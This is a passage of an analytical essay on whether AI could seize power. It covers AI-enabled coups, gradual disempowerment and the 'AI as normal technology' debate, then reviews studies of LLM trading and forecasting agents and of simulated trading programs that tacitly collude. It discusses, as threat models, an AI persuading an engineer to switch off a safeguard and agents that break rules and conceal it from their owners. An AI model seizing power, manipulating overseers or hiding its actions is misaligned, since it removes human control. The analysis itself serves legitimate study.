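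Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people today. Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and any of them may refuse an illegal order. AI could replace them, so a plotter would not have to persuade them of anything. Davidson and his co-authors name three things that would make this more dangerous:

- AI systems that are loyal only to an institution's leaders, and not to its rules
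- secret loyalties, which somebody builds into a system during development and which are hard to detect
- exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful systems

The coup could take several forms. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, discusses a takeover of existing armed forces, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled force, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last needs the least new technology, since elected leaders have dismantled checks and balances without AI.

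*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that somebody could gain power with persuasion only a little better than the best human's. It describes "something like an efficient market for power", which seems to mean that competition between ambitious people usually stops any one of them from getting too far ahead. But political geniuses have sometimes beaten this market in troubled times. AI companies also have unusual advantages, because their chatbots talk to almost a billion people and their models write code that runs nearly everywhere. A sceptic could answer that famous politicians mostly rose to power once, in one country, so it is hard to separate their talent from luck, just as it is with a fund manager who has had one very good decade.

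A coup by people could also turn into a takeover by AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use other people to control them.

**People gradually hand over decisions.** In *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in which machines get better and better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit, and people can no longer steer towards what they actually care about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops a similar idea at greater length. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and other large systems through current trends and incentives alone, without any single breakthrough or any hostile AI.

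Suppose a fund lets a program suggest trades, which a committee then approves. The program does well, and the committee rejects fewer of its suggestions. Reading them all costs money, so the fund shrinks the committee and later closes it. A rival fund keeps its committee, trades more slowly and loses clients. If ministries and newspapers also hand over their decisions this way, after some years nobody may understand those decisions well enough to start making them again. This could happen without anyone lying or seizing anything, because at each step the program only has to be better or cheaper than the person it replaces.

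This route therefore needs much less skill than Bostrom's. Its weak point is that people have a long time to notice. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who saw their influence shrinking might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention is possible, but only with a large effort that includes international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

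### AI as a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest case against this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. They consider this the typical outcome but attach no probabilities to it.

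Most of the essay describes a general worldview, but it also makes two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when they work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

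The reason for the first prediction is that much of the future is uncertain for everybody, and the best human forecasters may already be close to the limit. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a candidate's true chance of winning is 60%, a perfect forecaster says 60% and scores 0.24 on average, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25. A more intelligent forecaster could average below 0.24 only by finding information that changes the 60%. Prospect reported in 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions, where past data are least helpful.

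The second prediction assumes that people are harder to persuade when agreeing could hurt them. Someone who moves eight points on an agreement scale after talking to a chatbot loses nothing. An engineer who switches off a safeguard could lose her job, so she has good reason to be suspicious and to ask a colleague first. People also have a lot of practice dealing with salesmen and swindlers. This argument is strongest when people can see what they could lose, and weaker against an AI that lies about the risk or asks for many small favours in turn.

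Their third reason is that adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, people deciding to use those products, and that use spreading through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the large effects to take decades. Narayanan still held this view in 2026, when he told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that the changes would take decades, "not months or years".

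They also reject the comparison Bostrom relies on. In their view, AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who use AI. If they are right, the relevant contest is between an AI acting alone and an institution whose staff use similar AI. That contest would be much more even than one between an AI and unaided people, at least while the staff's AI remained on their side.

### Replies and later changes

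The essay drew many replies. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, published what *Understanding AI as a social technology* calls a "grumpy response". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, claims that events have already refuted the two predictions or soon will. It says the essay is probably popular mainly because people want it to be true.

The reply has some support on forecasting. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. If the best humans are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to equal them. Only a clear win, preferably over teams of people with simple tools, would refute their prediction. Alexander also thinks it is unclear how well AI does on other kinds of question, such as how an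 election result would change the chance of a market crash.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right, it might not do much to support their argument about markets either. In the example above, perfect knowledge improved the Brier score by only 0.01. But if a contract pays $1 when the candidate wins, and everyone else's forecast of 50% sets its price at 50 cents, the perfect forecaster expects to make 10 cents on each contract, a 20% return. An AI that scores only slightly better than people at forecasting could earn a good deal from many such contracts until prices adjusted.

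Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs and economic growth but rejects their view of risk. He thinks AI's unforeseen capabilities could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption was their argument about the labour market. They said it does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt new tools. They would rather counter misuse through resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society, than by restricting AI companies. In the coup scenario, a head of state who wanted to replace loyal officials with AI would still face slow adoption in the army and the ministries, but a small group of hackers would not.

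Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that he did not see an intelligence explosion from AI self-improvement coming soon, even though AI was doing a growing share of the work at AI companies. He pointed to programming, where many teams had let AI write nearly all their code but had become only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the essential, hard-to-specify tasks between the automated ones. If a tenth of the work still takes people as long as before, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even if machines do the rest instantly. A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, and that tenth might shrink.

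In the same note, Narayanan called this human bottleneck "a good thing" because it keeps people in control. He warned that this control can break down when self-improvement is fully automated, and he suggested that such automation would be a better target for regulation than computing power. The 2025 essay had said that control would need no drastic policy. A rule against one way of doing research may not count as drastic, but Narayanan does concede that AI built this way might stop being a tool.

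Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have revised the two predictions. *At a glance*, their list of their most important essays, runs to August 2026 and includes no title about forecasting or persuasion since the original essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they consider the possibility that their worldview is "almost tautological". If it is, hardly any event could count against it, so the two predictions are the best test of whether they are right.

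### Which results would count

Most of the steps are empirical, and the three routes need different ones.

| Claim | Route that needs it most | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can earn large sums by outsmarting markets | One AI seizes power | Positive alpha after costs for years, on large sums | Profits that vanish once rivals have similar models |
| AI research speeds itself up | One AI seizes power | Each equal improvement takes less time as AI does more of the work | AI does nearly all the tasks and progress keeps its old pace |
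| AI foresees political events better than people | One AI, or people using it | Clear wins over trained teams with simple tools | AI and the best teams level off at the same accuracy |
| AI can talk people into acting against their interests | One AI seizes power | People accept real losses more often than when a skilled human asks | Opinions shift, but people refuse once acting is costly |
| AI can replace the people on whom rulers depend | People use AI | A few people with AI run work that used to need many willing staff | Organizations keep needing people who can refuse |
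| AI hides what it does from its owners | One AI seizes power | Agents break explicit rules and conceal it, more so as they improve | Concealment becomes rarer in more capable agents |
| People stop being able to take decisions back | Gradual handover | Staff approve nearly everything and can't work without the program | Staff often overrule the program and can switch it off cheaply |

An AI's success in these tests is more informative than its failure. If an AI even once talks bank employees into handing over money at their own expense, we know that AI can do this. A failure is evidence only about that year's models, and later ones may succeed.

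The last row also involves a judgement that can't be made by experiment. Two people might agree that a ministry accepts 98% of a program's advice, and that it could go back to the old way within a year at great expense, but disagree about whether this is a loss of control or sensible delegation.

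## Tests of AI as trader and forecaster

Language models have not traded long enough to show alpha over many years, so researchers have run shorter tests. In some, models trade in live markets for days or weeks, usually with pretend money. In others, they trade through a past year as if it were happening now.

### Live trading and replays

In a live test, a model gets current prices and news, places orders and waits for the result. Most live tests use *paper trades*, which software fills at real prices with no money changing hands. The arenas LiveTradeBench, AI-Trader and Agent Market Arena send models prices and news as they arrive. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company nof1, gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*).

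In a live test, a model cannot have seen the outcomes beforehand because they have not happened yet, but the test cannot be repeated. If chip makers' shares rise during a six-week contest, a model that tends to buy them will probably win, and nobody can rerun those weeks to see how it would have done if they had not risen. Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* that a model released next year can never trade live on the days this year's leaderboard covers.

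A *backtest* replays a past market, so researchers can repeat it as often as they like and give every new model the same days. The risk is *look-ahead bias*, in which the trader being tested knows something nobody knew at the time. A language model may remember the period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match in ordering and 0 is no relationship. For moves after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is too low to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

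A replay of past markets can also let a program trade on news before it was published. Suppose a share closes at $100 at 16:00, the company raises its profit forecast at 16:05, and the share opens the next morning at $104 and closes at $103.90. A replay that matches news to prices by date pairs the headline with the $100 close. A program that buys on good news then seems to earn 3.9% in a day, although the headline came out five minutes after that close. If the program has to wait for the next open, it pays $104 and loses about 0.1%.

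Wang measured this effect with a simple trading rule based on headlines from 2026. The rule buys a share for one day when the company beats expectations or raises its outlook, and bets on a fall when the company misses or cuts. With headlines matched by date, it earned 32.0 basis points per trade ($32 on a $10,000 trade) over 444 trades. When it used the true publication times and traded from the next market open, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade ($6.70 on $10,000) over 458 trades.

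The difference comes from 178 headlines that companies and news sites published after the close. Matched by date, trades on those headlines earned 103.0 basis points each, so the other 266 trades must have lost about 15 each. The rule's entire profit therefore came from news the trader could not have had.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two more ways replays can mislead. *Survivorship bias* comes from testing only on companies that are still around, or still large, today. *Data-snooping bias* comes from trying many strategies on the same data until one of them works. Many well-known trading agents seem exposed to both. FinMem was tested on five shares over six months, and TradingAgents on three shares over three months.

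Li and colleagues reran FinMem on four well-known shares over the same six months, starting in October 2022, in which it had appeared to do well. Its developers had reported a gain of 61.8% on Tesla, while the share lost 20.5%. In the rerun, FinMem gained 5.3% with GPT-4o and 19.9% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both results were still much better than holding Tesla, but on Microsoft the GPT-4o version gained 12.8% and the GPT-4o-mini version lost 7.1%, while holding the share gained 21.2%. The team then built FINSABER, which replays two decades of trading in more than 100 shares, including those of companies that later left the stock exchange. In this test, the advantages that earlier studies had reported shrank a great deal and often disappeared.

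### Wang's replay of three markets

Wang's own benchmark, rta-bench-1, is the most careful of these tests. It replays three stretches of the US stock market: the rally from January to 11 November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and 2020, when prices fell by a third in 23 trading days and then recovered. Every fifth trading day, after the close, a model receives prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large companies and places buy and sell orders. It starts with $100,000, can hold at most ten shares and cannot bet on prices falling. Its orders go through at the next morning's open, minus trading costs that include a square-root price impact.

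To limit the role of memory, Wang ran each period both with real names and "blind", with aliases for the companies and numbers for the dates. He also tested the benchmark for leaks of future information. His software replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and replays the model's recorded answers. If this changes anything the model saw up to that day, there is a leak. He planted 48 leaks, and the check caught all of them, but only after he moved the chosen days to ones on which the agents made decisions. With the original days, the check missed three of the four kinds of leak in every 2026 run he tried.

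Six models from four companies completed 91 runs. Wang split each run's return into alpha and four exposures: to the market, to small companies, to growth companies and to recent winners. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. A single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so it would have to be around 14% to be significant. The average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a positive average alpha is unlikely for this group of models.

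In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return. This figure ignores plus and minus signs, so a run that earned 7 points from exposure and lost 2 through its choice of shares would count as 7/9, or 78%. Most of the exposure was to the market, and the agents kept much of their money in cash, so they generally earned less than the market when it rose and lost less when it fell. In 2026 the models averaged between −0.6% and 8.1% in their blind runs, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies earned 12.1%. In 2022 the fund lost 18.6% and every model lost less on average, but this isn't good evidence of skill because they held only 44% of their money in shares.

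They also timed the 2020 crash badly. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its lowest point in March, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

Wang then tested the 9,101 individual decisions by replacing each chosen share with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. Agents without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the actual agents ranked at the 54th. If the 91 runs were independent, luck alone would typically move that average by about 3 points either way, so 54 is not evidence of skill. The runs share the same markets, which makes the figure even less certain.

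The five models that traded regularly all preferred companies with good news, but good news had practically no relation to the next week's return. Two of the models also traded without headlines, and their returns changed by only −0.3 percentage points on average. The interval around that figure runs from −3.4 to +2.7, so the test could have missed an effect of a few points in either direction.

In Wang's tests, a simple trend-following rule earned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any agent, but this result is weaker than it looks. The rule was the best of five he tried, and another lost 6.5% in 2026. The 56 companies are also among today's largest, so the 2020 test applied the rule to companies that went on to do well. Holding equal amounts of all 56 shares earned 40.1% that year, against 17.2% for the index fund.

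The study is a preprint by a single author, who also wrote the software and runs its leaderboard. The models were small or mid-size, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They worked from a single standard prompt, without tools or long-term memory, and the three Claude models mostly had one run per period and mode. These limitations don't make the negative result wrong for the agents he tested, and he mentions that on KTD-Fin, a benchmark on Chinese shares, exposure also explained most of what such agents earned. But they leave open whether a much stronger model, or one with better data, would do better.

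### Tests in live markets

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, were more hopeful after two months of live paper trading in Agent Market Arena. They combined four agent designs with five models and let each agent make one decision a day on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. They report that their InvestorAgent design outperformed holding Tesla, but it did so only after adjusting for risk, with a Sharpe ratio (return above cash divided by volatility) of 6.47 against 6.00. The agent earned 40.8%, less than the 46.9% from holding the share. With so many combinations of design, model and asset, some of the best results were likely due to luck.

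*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models from August to October 2025, and all of them made money on US shares, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. Its results table has no index fund for comparison, so these gains could come entirely from a rising market. Models that people rate highly in conversation did no better than others. The correlation between a model's return on shares and its score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on such ratings, was 0.05.

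Yu and colleagues argue that the models were not guessing, because acting on old decisions made returns worse. They replaced each day's portfolio with the one the model had chosen 1 to 16 days earlier and compared the total returns. This evidence is weak for shares because their formula counts fewer days when the delay is longer, and in a rising market fewer days mean a smaller gain whether or not the decisions were good. A two-day delay even improved the return slightly.

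The University of Hong Kong tested ten models on trading currencies, a share index and precious metals for six weeks from April 2026. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that each model started with $100,000 but doesn't state whether the money was real. Results ranged from a 9.9% gain for Alibaba's Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the larger losses. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, describes the gaps between models as meaningful.

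That is hard to judge from one run per model. If ten traders had no skill, and luck moved each one's six-week result with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the best and worst would end up about 25 points apart on average, which is what happened here. Luck of that size seems plausible for accounts that trade with borrowed money. The release also names Qwen as the winner in one place but says in another that Kimi achieved the strongest return. Wang's repeated runs are another reason for caution, because two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

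Barton and colleagues built and studied two systems, one of which, DX Terminal Pro, traded with real money. People funded 3,505 accounts with the cryptocurrency ether, and a Qwen model used each account to trade 12 memecoins (joke currencies with no underlying business) for 21 days in early 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Owners still withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, so the larger accounts presumably did better.

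This was a harsh test, because every trade cost 2.3% in fees. An account that exchanged everything it held 30 times would lose half its money even if prices never moved. But fees explain only part of the losses in the second system, where agents traded contracts on Hyperliquid between June and August 2026, mostly in simulation. They had lost $217,000 by late July, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over one week in August, 15% of the active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may contain unusually good traders.

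Much of the loss came from how the agents managed their positions rather than which assets they picked. They typically borrowed to hold positions five times their stake, regardless of how volatile the asset was. About half of the positions that were up at least 3% at some point in their first day still closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatic exits at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have added 39 basis points per position, but would not have made the agents profitable. Small details of the software also affected the agents' choices. They saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the nearly identical fourth, which wasn't on the list.

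### The strongest models of 2026

The test with the newest models ran in October 2026. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 agents $100,000 each in paper money and told them to beat the S&P 500 fund. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Over seven trading days they gained 0.6% on average while the fund gained 1.9%, and 35 of the 200 beat it. Holding cash does not explain the gap, because the average agent still fell 1.2 points behind when compared with the same amount invested in the fund.

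GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to matching the fund, mainly because it kept 82% of its money in the fund itself. That is sensible for a trader with no edge, but it is little evidence of whether the model could find one.

Seven days is far too short to settle the question. On the third day the 200 accounts were together 0.4 points ahead of the fund, and four trading days later they were 1.2 points behind. Many of the accounts also made the same bet, so they were not 200 separate tests. All 50 agents on Claude Opus 5.5 bought the chip maker TSMC, including ten that had no contact with other agents, and the accounts lost a combined $112,000 on chip shares. Fayaz and colleagues, who work for the company Infinite Ascent, describe the study as exploratory. The four models also delegated their research to older or smaller ones such as GPT-5.5, so the study did not quite test the strongest models at full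 strength.

Barton and colleagues replayed 416 trading situations from seven days of their own records to Claude Fable 5, a leading model from June 2026, and two versions of Qwen 3.7. They measured how far each model fell short of the best achievable result. All three fell short by between 263 and 264 basis points, with no measurable difference between them. When the models had to pick a trade, their picks ranked at about the 50th percentile of the available choices, which is no better than chance. Claude Fable 5 was much more consistent when it faced the same situation again, but this did not improve its results, and it cost $204 to run, compared with $8 for one of the Qwen models. The test covers trades over short periods in one kind of market, where there may be little for even a very good model to find.

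| Test | Money | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (FINSABER) | Simulated | Two decades, replayed | Holding the shares, simple rules and older trading software | Earlier advantages shrink or vanish |
| Wang (rta-bench-1) | Simulated | Three periods of 217 to 253 trading days, replayed | Exposure and random picks | No significant alpha in 91 runs |
| Qian and colleagues (Agent Market Arena) | Simulated | Two months, live | Holding the same asset | InvestorAgent earned up to 40.8% on Tesla, holding it 46.9% |
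| Yu and colleagues (LiveTradeBench, shares) | Simulated | 50 trading days, live | No index fund | All 21 models gained |
| HKU Business School | $100,000 per model, unclear if real | Six weeks, live | Only the other models | +9.9% to −15.1% |
| Barton and colleagues (memecoins) | Real | 21 days, live | Breaking even | 16.2% of accounts made a profit |
| Barton and colleagues (Hyperliquid) | Mostly simulated | 69 days, live | Ordinary traders | 15% ahead over a week, against 53% |
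| Fayaz and colleagues | Simulated | Seven trading days, live | S&P 500 fund | +0.6%, against +1.9% |

The most favourable results come from tests that lasted two or three months and either had no index fund for comparison or included one share that rose sharply. The longer replays and the stricter comparisons showed no advantage. One would expect this pattern if the agents had little or no skill at picking investments, although none of the long tests used the strongest models.

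The results conflict on how well agents handle falling markets. Li and colleagues found that agents took too much risk in them and lost heavily, while Wang's agents lost less than the market in 2022. The difference may come from the set-up, since agents like FinMem trade a single stock, while Wang's could spread money over ten stocks and hold the rest in cash. The results also conflict on how much the choice of model matters. Qian and colleagues concluded that an agent's design matters more than the model inside it, and the fleets on Hyperliquid seem to support that. But with Qian's InvestorAgent design, the return on Tesla ranged from 10.6% to 40.8% depending on the model. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to know how much of that range was luck.

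### Forecasting world events

Forecasting contests avoid some of these problems. The questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data, and a contest can include hundreds of questions at once. ForecastBench compares models with *superforecasters*, people with the best records in forecasting contests. The Metaculus Cup is a recurring tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. If Alexander is right that AI forecasters have caught up with the best humans on traditional questions, they have done much better in these contests than in any of the trading tests.

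A high score in such a contest shows that the forecaster can find relevant facts, weigh them, and give a 70% chance only to things that happen roughly 70% of the time. These skills would be useful to an investor or a government. But someone else has already chosen the questions and worded them to have clear answers, so the contest doesn't test whether the forecaster can notice which questions to ask, which is a large part of judgement in politics or business.

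Winning a single tournament is weaker evidence of skill than doing well over many questions. In the earlier example of a candidate with a 60% chance, the perfect forecaster's Brier score was only 0.01 better on average than that of someone who says 50%, and luck moves the difference on each question by about 0.1. Over 50 such independent questions, the worse forecaster scores better about a quarter of the time. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after nearly 400 questions.

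### From a good forecast to a profit

A forecaster can win a contest by being closer to the truth than the other entrants, but can expect to profit in a market only by being closer to the truth than the price. Suppose an AI gives an event a 70% chance, its human rivals give it 62%, and 70% is right. The AI wins the contest, but if a contract that pays $1 when the event happens already costs 70 cents, the AI can expect no profit from trading it.

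Even when the price is wrong, the error may be too small to profit from. If traders sell the contract at 62 cents and buy it at 58, a forecaster who knows that the true chance is 61% cannot expect to profit by buying or selling at those prices. A trader's money is also tied up until the contract settles. A contract that costs 95 cents, has a 97% chance of paying out and settles in a year returns about 2% on average, which may be less than a savings account pays. Larger orders and competitors with the same forecast would shrink the profit further.

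Even correct forecasts can lose money if the bets are too large. Suppose a forecaster knows that each of 50 events has a 60% chance of happening, buys every contract at 50 cents, and wins 30 of the bets, as expected. If it stakes 20% of its money on each bet, $1,000 grows to about $2,740. If it stakes half, the same 30 wins leave it with about $183, because recovering from a 50% loss takes a 100% gain.

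LiveTradeBench's trial on prediction markets suggests that language models have had trouble with this step. Over the same 50 trading days in 2025, the 21 models also made paper bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on questions such as whether the United States would enter a recession that year. Seventeen lost money, and the median model lost 22%. The best, Claude Sonnet 3.7, gained 20.5%. Success with shares didn't carry over. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares but lost a third of its money on Polymarket.

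Yu and colleagues describe one of the mistakes. On 13 October, most models reacted to news by abruptly switching from betting against a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine that year to betting on one, and they did not profit from the switch. Bet size also seems to have contributed to the losses. DeepSeek-R1's average daily return was slightly above zero, but its account swung so widely that it finished down 13%.

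These models are a year or more older than the forecasters Alexander was writing about, and they bet on only ten questions at a time. A model that matches superforecasters might well have lost less. To test whether it could make money, somebody would have to record its forecasts and the market prices at the same moment, for hundreds of questions, and calculate what it would have earned at the prices on offer.

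## Simulated markets: collusion, herding and rule-breaking

The live tests and replays measured how well a model does against a market, but they could not show how a market changes when many of its traders are programs that react to one another. Real data help only a little, because traders who collude hide it and mass withdrawals are rare. Some of what people fear is also not yet possible on a large scale. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a committee of Parliament in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the whole financial system.

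In a simulation, researchers know what an asset is really worth and what each program could observe. They can also run the same market many times and change one thing.

### Two traders who learn to hold back

Traders who have the same information would all earn more if they all placed smaller orders, but each can gain by placing a larger one. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs learn on their own to keep their orders small. This would be *tacit collusion*, in which traders keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

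Their market is a modified version of Kyle's. Each round has a new asset that expires when the round ends, like an option on its last day. Two programs get exact information about its payoff before trading, and noise traders place random orders. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price to limit both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

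Before ordering, each program sees the asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. It then chooses one of 15 order sizes. It cannot see its rival's orders or send messages, and it has no information about what determines its profits.

The programs use *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of 46,500 scores, one for every combination of what it can observe and what it can order. After each round it updates the score of the order it has just placed:

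new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score available in the next round)

At first the program mostly chooses orders at random, so that it tries everything. Over time it increasingly picks the order with the highest score. Because the formula includes the next round, an order that makes money now but leads to a worse situation gets a lower score.

To see what the programs have to learn, suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its average value, the price starts at that average, and each share ordered raises the price by a tenth of a cent.

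| | Orders (shares) | Price rise | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 and 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 and 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 each |
| One cheats | 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

A trader who cheats earns an extra $2,250 once. If both traders then go back to competing, the cheater loses $2,000 each round, so after two rounds the cheater is worse off than if they hadn't cheated.

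Dou and colleagues measure collusion as the part of the possible gain that the traders achieve:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The measure is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. With little noise and many investors who ignore the news, it averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs. In the example, that would be a profit of $17,500 for each trader. Even so, the programs' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because two competing traders already keep most of what a cartel would earn. Larger groups would have more to gain from colluding, but in the simulations the measure fell as the number of traders rose from four to nine.

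### Punishment and excessive caution

How the programs come to collude depends on how much the price reveals. When there is little noise, a strong price move is a sign that somebody placed a large order, and the programs learn a pattern that resembles punishment:

1. While both programs order mostly at random, large orders earn the most and get the highest scores.
2. Both programs then settle on large orders. The price moves close to the true value, profits drop, and the scores of large orders sink.
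3. Occasional random orders reveal that small orders do better after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Once both programs place small orders in that situation, the price again moves only moderately, so the situation repeats itself.
4. After a strong price move, large orders still have the best scores, so both programs return to them for a while.

When Dou and colleagues forced one trained program to order too much for a single round, it earned more and its rival earned less. In the next round both traded aggressively and both did worse as a result, although neither program has any concept of cheating. The researchers also added unexpected noise orders. An order of about 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect on later rounds, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading. In the most convincing test, the programs could no longer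 observe the previous price, and the measure of collusion dropped to zero.

When there is a lot of noise, the programs can't learn this pattern, but they still earn more than competition should allow because of a mistake in how they learn. If a program places a large order and the noise traders happen to order in the same direction, it loses heavily. That order's score falls so far that the program stops choosing it, so the score is never corrected. After good luck, the program repeats the order, and later results correct the score. Luck affects large orders more, so the programs tend to stop placing them, and two overcautious programs earn more than two that compete properly. When Dou and colleagues forced one program in this market to order too much, its rival did not react. They call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through excessive caution "artificial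 stupidity".

As noise increases, measured collusion first falls because punishment stops working, then rises again as caution replaces it. Caution is also the only mechanism when few investors ignore the news, the case closest to Kyle's original model.

More capable programs would probably change this balance. They should learn that larger orders are more profitable and stop being excessively cautious. Punishment might become more common, since collusion through punishment grew stronger when the programs could also observe past orders or a longer price history.

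The profits come from the other investors. In the market with little noise, each program made about 54 units of money per round, and the investors who ignore the news lost about 108. Collusion also made prices less accurate, so people who rely on market prices would be worse off too, even if they never trade against the programs.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which to him means a secret agreement. He asks how there can be one when Dou and colleagues deny any "agreement, communication, or intent". They instead define collusion by behaviour: traders earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. The losses to investors are the same whatever one calls it. But Brown's objection has some force in the case of excessive caution, where neither program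 responds to what the other does. Dou and colleagues concede that earlier researchers might not have counted this as collusion.

### A run on a sound fund

The same kind of learning mistake can also hurt the programs that make it. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, put AI investors in a simulated investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must decide at the same moment whether to withdraw. Those who leave get $1 each. To raise each dollar, the fund has to sell $1.25 worth of assets, which hurts those who stay. If W investors leave, staying pays on average:

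payoff = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

θ (theta) is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0.4 to 1. At 0.6, an investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody leaves but only $0.79 if the other 29 leave, so the best choice depends on what the others do. At 0.8, an investor who stays gets $1.60 if nobody leaves and $1.05 if all the others leave, so nobody has a reason to leave.

In one version of the game, the fund pays this amount for certain. In the other, the fund's strength, θ, is the probability that it pays; otherwise it defaults and pays nothing. When it does pay, it pays twice the average if θ is 0.5 and slightly more than the average if θ is near 1. The average payoff stays the same, so investors who care only about the average should act as before.

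 At 0.8, for instance, the fund doubles its investors' money four times out of five and loses all of it the fifth time.

Anand and colleagues ran the game with two kinds of AI investor. The Q-learning investors played 500,000 training rounds. The language-model investors were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, each of which read a description of the game and made one decision.

| Strength of the fund | Theory | Q-learning, certain payoff | Q-learning, possible default | Language model, either version |
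|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All leave | All leave | All leave | All leave |
| 0.5 to 0.77 | All leave or all stay | All leave below about 0.56, none above | All leave | Some leave |
| 0.77 to about 0.85 | All stay | All stay | All leave | All stay |
| Above about 0.85 | All stay | All stay | All stay | All stay |

All of the Q-learning investors withdrew from a fund that had a strength of 0.8 and might default, while none of the language models did.

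The cause is what psychologists call the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves as well. Suppose an investor's score for staying has settled at its correct value of 1.6, and the score for leaving is 1. Each default cuts the score for staying by a tenth, so five defaults in a row bring it to 0.94. A run like that has about a 1 in 3,000 chance, but over a long training period it is almost certain to happen. The investor then leaves every time and, once it has stopped experimenting, never learns that staying was better. A default hits everyone in the fund at once, which probably helps explain why they all turn against it together.

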